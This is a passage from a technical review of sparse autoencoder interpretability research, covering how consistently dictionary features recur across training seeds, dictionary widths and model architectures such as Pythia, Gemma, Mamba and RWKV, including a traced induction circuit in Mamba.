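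Gerasimov and colleagues could recover some of the 20 true features. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and sorted what remained into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents had been. This method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model. The researchers also caution that the artificial case shows one way instability can arise, and does not prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 is unstable for the same reason.

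### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of autoencoders to find the reliable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tested whether a single run contains enough information to identify them. They computed six statistics for each latent in their Pythia-70M dictionaries and fitted a simple classifier to tell stable latents, with matches in both other runs, from unstable ones, with matches in neither. The table gives each statistic's AUROC, the chance that a random stable latent scores higher than a random unstable one (0.5 for guessing).

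| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Mean cosine with the ten nearest latents in the same dictionary | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Increase in error when the latent is removed | 0.802 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.610 |
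| Encoder bias | Offset that sets how easily it activates | 0.545 |
| All six together | | 0.869 |

The classifier also works on other models. When fitted on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, while a classifier fitted on Pythia-410M's own labels scored 0.831. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier fitted on GPT-2's labels, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's ranges. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

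Crowded latents recur across runs more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to learn an isolated direction but could learn different directions in a crowded region.

Crowding might predict stability only because both depend on cosines between decoder vectors. To test this, Lim and colleagues repeated the prediction after randomly rotating the partner dictionary, which leaves its crowding unchanged. No match then reached the 0.7 threshold, so they labelled the latents with the closest matches as stable, keeping the same share as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501).

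The activations of matched pairs agreed better in crowded regions, with a median correlation of 0.95 among the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 among the most isolated tenth. This makes it less likely that crowded latents passed the threshold by matching neighbours of their true counterparts.

Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against one shared-subspace explanation, in which a latent passes the threshold because every run puts some direction near it. The test is convincing for stable latents, which have specific counterparts. But Gerasimov and colleagues make their subspace claim mainly about unstable latents, which by definition have no match to check, so both accounts can be right.

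Activation frequency is a weak predictor here partly because the test excludes rare latents, among which frequency matters most. Lim and colleagues left out any latent active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity across seeds for a TopK dictionary with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches, and those active between 2.4 and 54 times per million averaged 0.74. The next two frequency groups, which cover almost all the remaining latents, averaged 0.84 and 0.89.

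### Wider dictionaries and rarer features

The instability of rare latents suggests an explanation for the lower overlap of many wide dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop it into a theory. They assume that a model's representation of every text is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, far longer than any dictionary. They then prove that a good enough dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

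$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of texts that contain the atom, the sum covers all atoms except the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. The guarantee requires a suitable number of active latents and sufficiently varied data.

If this is right, many latents of a small dictionary should have counterparts in every larger one. Peng and colleagues call such latents persistent. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. With 4,096 latents, 72.6% were persistent for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4% for the other, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. For three of the Gemini dictionaries, they also trained a second seed:

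| Latents | Active per text | Matched in the other seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The share of latents matched across seeds falls from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grows, but the number matched rises from 470 to 17,856. This is consistent with wider dictionaries mostly adding rare features. However, the widest of the three dictionaries also has twice as many active latents, which lowers overlap in other experiments, so width may not explain the whole drop.

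The first row also shows that a latent can recur across seeds without being a basic unit. At least 167 of the 512 latents recur in the other seed but are missing from at least one larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues think such latents are often mixtures of basic units. One latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which have separate latents in the largest dictionary. Small dictionaries may agree so well partly because every seed finds the same convenient mixtures.

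The experiments support the theory's predictions but do not prove that atoms exist. The theorem also guarantees much less recovery than the experiments found. If the $n$th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/n^2$, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, so the theorem does not explain why about 70% of latents persist.

### Whether there is a right dictionary to find

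Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. They tested completeness by adding latents from a 1,536-latent GPT-2 dictionary to a 768-latent one. Latents without a close match in the smaller dictionary, such as one for "make sure", tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed information.

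In a test of whether latents can be broken down further, a second autoencoder was trained on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It approximated each vector as a sum of about four directions with more general meanings. For a latent representing Albert Einstein, these included directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The decomposition is only partial, explaining 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors.

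Leask and colleagues blame the pressure to use few latents at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but each coloured shape then needs two, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can give every combination its own latent and use only one at a time. Training therefore favours the nine, even though the six are more basic.

This is good evidence that dictionaries of different widths divide the same activations differently. It is weaker evidence about seeds, because Leask and colleagues varied the width. Theirs is also one of the two earlier studies that found over 90% overlap between seeds, so a dictionary can be repeatable across seeds even if it isn't canonical.

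Peng and colleagues offer a different explanation of the composite latents, which is that they may arise when too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Their 512-latent Gemini dictionary has a general latent that is active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and on most other words beginning with "a". At 2,048 latents, "ab" has its own latent, and the general one is active on only 24% of "ab" words. At 131,072 latents, the general latent is again active on 95% of them, alongside the specific ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew from 768 to 98,304. Too tight a limit could have produced some of their composites, but nobody has repeated their test on GPT-2 with a looser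 one.

Single directions may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and year. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or curved surface. Gradually moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use this geometry.

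A dictionary can represent a curve with a few latents that together span the space containing it, or with many latents that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries fall in between, using more latents than the space has dimensions. When the curve represents calendar years, for example, some latents respond to the last digit and so activate every ten years, while others respond to the decade. Many arrangements reconstruct the curve equally well, so dictionaries trained from different seeds could learn different ones.

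Bhalla and colleagues present this as a natural explanation of instability, though they did not compare seeds. The recurring subspaces in GPT-2 support it. The unstable latents fit it less well, because most of them respond to fragments of words and few represent anything like temperatures or colours. But spelling may itself form a space that can reasonably be divided in many ways. One unstable latent responds to words starting with "wa", "por", "po" and the like, which looks like one arbitrary grouping among many. Peng and colleagues reply that curves do not rule out atoms, because separate features that tend to be active together can also produce a curved shape.

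### Instability as a fault to repair

Song and colleagues think researchers have given up on repeatable dictionaries too early. They rely on a uniqueness theorem. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $k$ dictionary vectors, and no two such sums give the same result. Then, with enough varied data, only one dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. Real dictionaries always leave some error, so the theorem does not guarantee they will agree.

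In simulations, agreement between runs depended on whether the dictionary size matched the number of true features. TopK autoencoders with as many latents as true features recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.97. With 160 latents for 80 features, each run still matched the true features closely (0.95), but separate runs agreed less with one another (0.77) because they used their spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the runs agreed even less (0.60). Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers cannot set the dictionary size to match.

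On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the most agreement between TopK dictionaries, and reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. This may not be an improvement on earlier results, because Lim and colleagues report a similar average, 0.79, for dictionaries in which about 36% of latents lacked a match in at least one of two other runs.

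Song and colleagues also found TopK dictionaries more consistent than ReLU ones with an L1 penalty, while Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups used different models and measures. Differences in how they trained their ReLU autoencoders may also have contributed to the disagreement, since Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary contained many rarely active latents with poor matches.

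Several groups have changed the method. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found an average cosine of only about 0.5 between TopK dictionaries for the image model DINOv2. Its archetypal autoencoders require every decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which keeps the vectors from settling in directions far from the data. The paper reports much better agreement, but *Aligned Training* attributes the gain to shared starting weights, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from the design on text.

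*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes the encoder instead. An ordinary autoencoder computes all its activations in one pass, which is fast but often misses the best sparse combination. Choi and colleagues search for a good combination separately for each input. In four tests on vision and language models, this made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder. The gain over the most consistent of the six may be smaller, but this is the most direct evidence that some of the disagreement comes from imperfect training.

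Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near duplicates, and used those that had reappeared most often to start a new dictionary of 16,384 latents. After training on only about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. Explanations of its latents scored slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether latents isolate particular concepts. A dictionary started from the least repeatable latents reconstructed the activations worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same length of time.

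Pooling does not remove the cause of the disagreement. During the brief training, some of the chosen latents moved toward directions that recur less often. The training objective rewards only reconstruction, and Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that less repeatable directions can help with this. A method that also aims for repeatability may have to give up some reconstruction accuracy. When the researchers changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, fewer latents were unstable, but the reconstructions became substantially worse.

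## Dictionaries matched across model seeds, sizes, families and architectures

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries for a single model differ even when only the autoencoder's seed changes. A useful comparison therefore measures how much more they differ when the model also changes.

### Two transformers that differ in their seed

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, then fitted a dictionary to the feed-forward layer of each. For every latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with its own. They then matched the two models' neurons in the same way.

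| Units compared | Number per model | Median correlation with best match |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 4,096 | 0.72 |
| Neurons | 512 | 0.46 |

The dictionaries show more of the similarity between runs than the neurons do, as would be expected if neurons combine features differently in each run. In the earlier example, two neurons that both respond to French but otherwise respond to different things had a correlation of 0.49. Some of the gap between latents and neurons may come from the search, since each latent had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron.

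Half of the latents had a best match below 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the two dictionaries may have divided some features differently, or that the two models may have learned different features. Their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because both the model and the autoencoder changed.

Two latents that are active on the same text could affect the model's output differently, so Bricken and colleagues also compared matched latents by their direct effects on the score of every token in the vocabulary. These effects agreed much less than the activations did. The activations of a latent for Arabic script and its counterpart correlated at 0.91, but their effects correlated at only 0.23. In the most extreme case, both latents responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their effects correlated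 negatively.

Most of this disagreement concerns tokens that hardly matter. A full stop follows "pone" in these citations, and both latents strongly raise the full stop's score. Their effects on all other tokens are small and look like noise. Those tokens were already implausible, so small changes to their scores barely affect the prediction. Bricken and colleagues therefore tried a measure that considers only the token that actually came next, multiplying the latent's activation by its effect on that token's score. By this measure, latents with similar activations usually had similar effects.

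### Aligning two models with a rotation

Comparing activations avoids the problem that the residual streams of two models may be rotated relative to each other. Suppose one model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0.8, 0.6), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The second model's vectors are the first model's rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, so "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in both models. But the two vectors for "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0, which makes the models appear to disagree completely.

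To find such a rotation for real models, researchers run both on the same text and solve the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I}\ \lVert A_2\,O - A_1 \rVert_F.$$

Each row of $A_1$ is the first model's activation vector for one input, minus the average vector, and the same row of $A_2$ is the second model's vector for the same input. The matrix $O$ can be any rotation or reflection, so both models need the same number of coordinates. The best $O$ can be computed exactly from the singular value decomposition $A_2^{\top}A_1 = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ only stretches. It is $R = UV^{\top}$. Since rotations and reflections preserve distances and angles, a close fit means that the distances and angles between representations are nearly the same in both models.

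*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models that were each trained on a single language, and tests how often a representation in one model can be matched to its counterpart in another. Without any alignment, the closest candidate was the right one 0.2% of the time. After a single rotation, it was right 88.7% of the time. Mappings that could also stretch the space had a lower mean squared error (0.44 instead of 0.69) but found the right match less often. Stretching distorts the angles that a rotation preserves. These results are good evidence that the models arrange their representations similarly despite different training data, but they don't show that the models divide those representations into the same features, since the comparison used whole activation vectors.

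McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applies the idea to dictionaries and argues that separately trained models share their features up to an unknown random rotation. McCann makes the same argument in a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. This is one independent researcher's result, from a tiny network trained on bracket sequences and from nine seeds of Pythia-70m.

McCann's main test uses only one dictionary. It applies an autoencoder trained on the first seed of Pythia-70m to the activations of another seed, first unchanged and then after a Procrustes rotation. This avoids the disagreement that a second autoencoder could add if two dictionaries were matched. The ranges below cover seven positions in the residual stream.

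| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of a latent's activations in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

A negative value in the first row means that the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation. Rotation fixes this almost completely. In the bracket network, however, McCann also gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The autoencoder explained 94–98% of the noise's variance, compared with 98–99% for another seed's rotated activations. Good reconstruction therefore requires little more than a matching mean and covariance, so the improvement from rotation is limited evidence for common features.

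The other two rows are more informative about individual features. Even after rotation, only 15–51% of latents met a fairly loose standard for behaving similarly in the two models. McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between seeds, but that no rotation can remove the rest. The bracket network also shows signs of real differences between seeds. After McCann aligned the weights of two seeds as well as possible, the damage from removing each of ten components in one seed had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage in the other.

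McCann also argues that the rotation between two seeds is completely random. A rotation's distance from the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place, is

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The average for Pythia was 31.99, and a test of the rotations' eigenvalues also found no difference from random ones. This supports the view that each seed ends up with unrelated coordinates. It is no evidence that the features are the same, because the best rotation between two unrelated sets of activations would look random too.

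McCann found that, before any rotation, the decoder vectors of dictionaries for different Pythia seeds had an average best cosine of 0.91–0.93, which is hard to reconcile with McCann's other findings. If the two coordinate systems were randomly rotated relative to each other, the best match among 4,096 vectors in 512 dimensions should have a cosine below 0.2. The high cosines could be explained by the autoencoders sharing starting weights, as might also be the case for the Gemma Scope dictionaries. McCann used only about 65,000 token positions to train and evaluate the autoencoders, so dictionaries that started out identical could easily have stayed similar.

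The LessWrong post uses these cosines to argue that earlier studies, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, measured universality badly. But Bricken and colleagues matched features between their two models by activation correlation, which does not depend on the coordinate system, so the criticism does not affect their result.

### Models of different sizes and generations

A rotation can't align models whose residual streams have different numbers of dimensions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used measures that work for any two widths. They relied mostly on dictionaries that other groups had already published, and their main comparisons were these:

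| Models | Layers | Dimensions | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 6 and 12 | 512 and 768 | 32,768 |
| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 18 and 26 | 2,048 and 2,304 | 16,384 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 26 and 42 | 2,304 and 3,584 | 16,384 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 32 and 32 | 4,096 and 4,096 | 65,536 and 32,768 |

Lan and colleagues do not claim that the dictionaries contain exactly the same latents. Their hypothesis is that latents with similar meanings are arranged similarly in relation to one another. For example, if the vectors for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their counterparts should be close together in the other. The test has four steps:

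1. Run both models on the same 10,000 to 30,000 tokens and pair each latent in one dictionary with the most strongly correlated latent in the other.
2. Discard pairs if one of the latents has punctuation, a space, a line break or padding among its five strongest activations. Also discard pairs with no word in common among those activations, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1.
3. Discard pairs in which several latents have the same partner.
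4. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining latents into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, so that row $i$ of each belongs to the same pair, and compare the matrices.

The pairing uses activations and the comparison uses decoder weights, so choosing well-correlated pairs does not automatically produce a high score. In some layers, pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 still had a similarity score near zero.

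### Two measures of arrangement

The first measure is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It begins by reducing each matrix to its main directions of variation, using $X = U_X S_X V_X^{\top}$ and keeping the first $k$ columns of $U_X$, and likewise for $Y$. It then looks for the weighted combination of columns on each side that gives the highest correlation across the pairs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(U_{X,k}\,a,\ U_{Y,k}\,b\big).$$

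Next, it finds the best combinations uncorrelated with the first ones, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. A score of 1 means a linear map can turn the main directions of one set into those of the other. The map can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

The second measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares distances. It computes the distance between every two latents within each model,

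$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert_2,$$

and then takes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances, which depends only on their ranking. Suppose the distances between latents for "Monday", "Tuesday" and "rage" are 0.6, 1.4 and 1.3 in one model and 0.8, 1.5 and 1.4 in another. The order is the same in both, so the score is 1.

Both measures ignore rotation but depend on how the rows are paired. Lan and colleagues therefore built a null baseline by shuffling the rows of one matrix, usually 100 times, and checking how often a shuffled pairing scored as high as the real one. This baseline is especially important for SVCCA with small sets of latents, because combinations of many columns can correlate highly across a few rows by chance.

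### Similar arrangements, mostly in the middle layers

For almost all pairs of layers after the first, the real pairing scored higher than nearly all random ones. The middle layers were the most similar. Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. In the Pythia models, layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger model. The first layer of each model was not significantly similar to any layer of the other.

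RSA scores were much lower. The same two Gemma layers scored 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. If one dictionary were a rotated copy of the other, both measures would give 1, so the relation between these models must be looser than a rotation. But RSA may understate the similarity. Most vectors in a large dictionary are nearly perpendicular, so when scaled to length 1 they are about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and small errors can change the ranking of these almost equal distances.

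The scores also depend on the filters. Between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.03 when several latents could share a partner and 0.35 when they could not. Lan and colleagues call the 0.03 an anomaly. For most other layers, the change was small.

A low similarity score between two models is not enough to show that they differ, because the score also depends on the quality of the dictionaries. When Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders from different seeds on the same Pythia-70m, the average SVCCA score between corresponding layers was only 0.376. These autoencoders were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the published Pythia ones. In a small one-layer model trained on children's stories, autoencoders from two seeds scored 0.94 after filtering.

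Lan and colleagues also checked whether the similarity could come from the text alone, since autoencoders find interpretable latents even in networks with random weights. They compared a trained Pythia-70m with a randomised one and found very low scores, and only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters. Their other briefly trained dictionaries kept only 2–4% of pairs, so the low survival rate is weak evidence. The low scores are better evidence that the method detects something the models learned in training.

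### The pairs that the filters removed

The high scores describe only the latents that passed the filters, which were a minority everywhere. Lan and colleagues put the typical share at about 20%, with a range of 10–30%. Their detailed counts are often lower:

| Models | Latents per dictionary | Pairs kept, depending on the layers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 32,768 | 1,880 to 7,553 | 6% to 23% |
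| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 1,266 to 4,650 | 8% to 28% |

On average, about 13% of latents remained after selecting those with a clear counterpart across the 55 layer combinations of the two Pythia models. For the Llama models, which had an SVCCA score of 0.3 at layer 25, 7% remained. An SVCCA score of 0.70 therefore means that the selected latents are arranged similarly, not that 70% of features are shared.

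The remaining latents may still have counterparts. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 8,170 pairs passed the filter for punctuation and similar tokens, but only 4,796 remained after pairs with a common partner were removed. Many of the 3,374 removed pairs may involve narrower or broader versions of a feature that both models represent. The punctuation filter probably removes meaningful latents too. Lan and colleagues point out that a latent active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent a name from earlier in the sentence, while one active on the mark in "that cat ate!" may represent food.

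The small text samples are another problem. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would occur about three times in 30,000 tokens, too few for a reliable correlation. The filters also require a common word among the strongest activations, which favours latents for particular words over latents for abstract properties. The study therefore best measures the arrangement of fairly common features that are easy to recognise from single words.

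### Similarity by topic

Lan and colleagues then grouped latents by topic. They listed keywords for each topic and selected pairs of latents whose strongest activations included one of its keywords. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each family, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets.

| Topic | Pythia: number of pairs | Pythia: score | Gemma 1 and 2: number of pairs | Gemma 1 and 2: score |
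|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

All the scores are well above the shuffled averages, although with only 21 pairs the result for countries in Gemma could be chance (p = 0.07). The scores are also higher than those of same-sized groups of randomly chosen latents. The order of the topics is less informative because it differs between the models. Emotions come first in Pythia and second in Gemma, while countries fall from second place to fifth.

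The topic labels are also imprecise. Of the 24 latents for emotions in Pythia-70m, four had "free" among their strongest tokens, and others had "kind" or "trust", words that often don't refer to emotions. The names of the months, a more specific group, gave the clearest result by the stricter measure, with an RSA score of 0.76 in Pythia, compared with 0.46 for emotions and about 0.10 for time and countries. The months have a fixed order that both models could easily learn from text, which may be why the distances between their latents agree so well.

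Each pair of models in this study comes from one developer's series and shares a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Lan and colleagues needed a shared tokenizer because they correlated activations token by token. Their results cover differences in size and generation within a family, but do not show how a Gemma dictionary would compare with a Llama one. Similarity was highest for the most closely related models they tested, Gemma 1 2B and its fine-tuned version, which kept about half of their feature pairs at layer 12 and had an SVCCA score of 0.84.

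### A transformer and a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared models with different architectures and measured all the latents, without filtering. The models were Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, and a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Mamba has no attention. It processes text from left to right, updating a fixed-size running summary, called its state, at each token. The two models have the same tokenizer, training text and residual stream width.

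Wang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any Mamba latent, in any layer, over a million tokens of text.

Wang and colleagues added two reference comparisons that Lan and colleagues lacked for their larger models. In one, they matched the Pythia latents with those of another Pythia trained from a different seed. In the other, they kept the original Pythia and changed only the autoencoders' seed.

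| What differs from the original Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder seed | 0.806 |
| Model seed | 0.725 |
| Architecture (Mamba) | 0.681 |
| Random autoencoder (baseline) | below 0.2 |

Retraining the autoencoders without changing the model lowers the average correlation by 0.194 from a perfect match. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by a further 0.044. These differences are only a rough guide, because averages of correlations do not divide neatly into causes. But about three-fifths of the total shortfall of 0.319 in the Mamba comparison appears without any change to the model, which a researcher who had only that comparison might wrongly attribute to architecture.

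The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers, which gives each Pythia latent about 590,000 candidate matches, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia. When Wang and colleagues matched Mamba latents to Pythia instead, the average best correlation was 0.74, higher than in the main comparison. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple, easily matched features.

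More than 55% of the Pythia latents had a Mamba match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Neurons matched much less well, with an average best correlation of 0.291 and fewer than 15% above 0.4. Mamba has no exact equivalent of a transformer's feed-forward neurons, so Wang and colleagues used the outputs of a similar nonlinear function. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds a related advantage for sparse latents by comparing each input's ten nearest neighbors in different models. These neighbors usually agreed more between models when the researchers used latents instead of the original embeddings, especially if one model handled images and the other text.

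### Simple features match best

A low correlation doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. Suppose that two latents for the same theme are active on the same five passages out of 100, with activations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in one model and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the other. Their correlation is only 0.62, even though they pick out exactly the same passages.

Wang and colleagues found that this affects complex features most. They had GPT-4o rate the complexity of the latents from 1 (a single token) to 4 (a theme that occurs in varied contexts). Simpler latents matched better, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as particular letters, prefixes or punctuation marks. More abstract pairs often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, although they seemed to represent the same thing. Most latents with correlations below about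 0.2 had no clear meaning.

When only the autoencoder's seed changed, the relation was weaker, and the simplest latents matched slightly worse than those one step more complex. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that latents for word fragments are the least likely to recur in one model.

To correct for complexity, Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. If a latent matches poorly in both models only because its theme is abstract, the difference should be close to zero. For more than 60% of the latents, the two correlations differed by less than 0.05, and for 90% the difference was between −0.23 and 0.07.

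The latents with the largest negative differences are the most likely candidates for features that Mamba lacks. However, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture, because they could not reliably tell a missing feature from an abstract one with different activation strengths. Their result also covers only features that the autoencoders found, so rare features that no dictionary captured might differ more between the two architectures.

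### Larger models and a third architecture

The order of the three comparisons stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the autoencoders, the evaluation text and the size of the models. These are some of the averages:

| Setting | Autoencoder seed | Another Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
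| TopK autoencoders | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Evaluation on computer code | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

All three correlations were higher for the models with 2.8 billion parameters. Agreement between autoencoders for the same model also rose, so the larger models may simply be easier to describe consistently. At this size, changing from one version of Pythia to another lowered the average by 0.031, and changing to Mamba lowered it by a further 0.055. Changing the architecture therefore does not always have a smaller effect than a new training run.

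TopK autoencoders gave the lowest numbers, in line with their lower repeatability in the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues. The drop from one Pythia model to another was also smaller with TopK than with the original autoencoders (0.046 against 0.081), so the choice of autoencoder affects both the overall level of the numbers and how different the models appear.

Wang and colleagues also tested RWKV-169M, a hybrid of a transformer and an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. Here the result depends strongly on which model one starts from:

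| Latents of | Best matches in | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Mamba | 0.68 |
| Mamba | Pythia | 0.74 |
| Pythia | RWKV | 0.61 |
| RWKV | Pythia | 0.49 |
| Mamba | RWKV | 0.71 |
| RWKV | Mamba | 0.55 |

Mamba's latents have good matches in RWKV, but many of RWKV's latents have no close match in either of the other models. These latents could represent features that only RWKV learned, or RWKV's autoencoders could be noisier. Retraining the autoencoders on RWKV, as Wang and colleagues did for Pythia, would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the evidence that architecture has only a small effect is strong for Mamba but not for architectures in general.

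### The same induction algorithm, one token later

Matching features in Pythia and Mamba also tend to occur at similar relative depths. A latent in layer $l$ of Pythia usually has its best match near layer $2l$ of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that matching neurons in different GPT-2 runs also tend to occur at similar depths.

Similar features could still take part in different computations, so Wang and colleagues looked for Mamba's version of the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the circuit predicts "Potter".

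In a transformer, two attention heads do this together. The first copies information about the previous token, so the position of "Potter" also records that "Harry" came before it. When "Harry" appears again, the second head attends to the position with this record and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

Mamba has no attention heads, so it must store the pair in its state. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how it does this. They ran the model on the original text and on a version with one of the two words changed, then copied selected internal values from the second run into the first. If the score of the correct word falls, those values must have carried the information. The state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect, and layer 20 had a smaller one.

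The information entered this state one token later than expected, at "said" rather than "Potter" in the example. Before the state changes, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens just before it. At "said", this step combines "Harry" and "Potter" and writes both into the state. The model can then retrieve "Potter" when it reads "Harry" again.

Both models therefore store each token together with the one before it and use the earlier token to look up the later one. In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, they match at the algorithmic level but differ in implementation. The evidence comes from one circuit traced by hand, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the similarity with an automated method. Mamba's design does not require the delay, since it could write the pair into its state as soon as it reads "Potter". Wang and colleagues do not know what causes the delay, but they saw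 it again in a preliminary look at how Mamba identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

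## One dictionary trained on several language models at once

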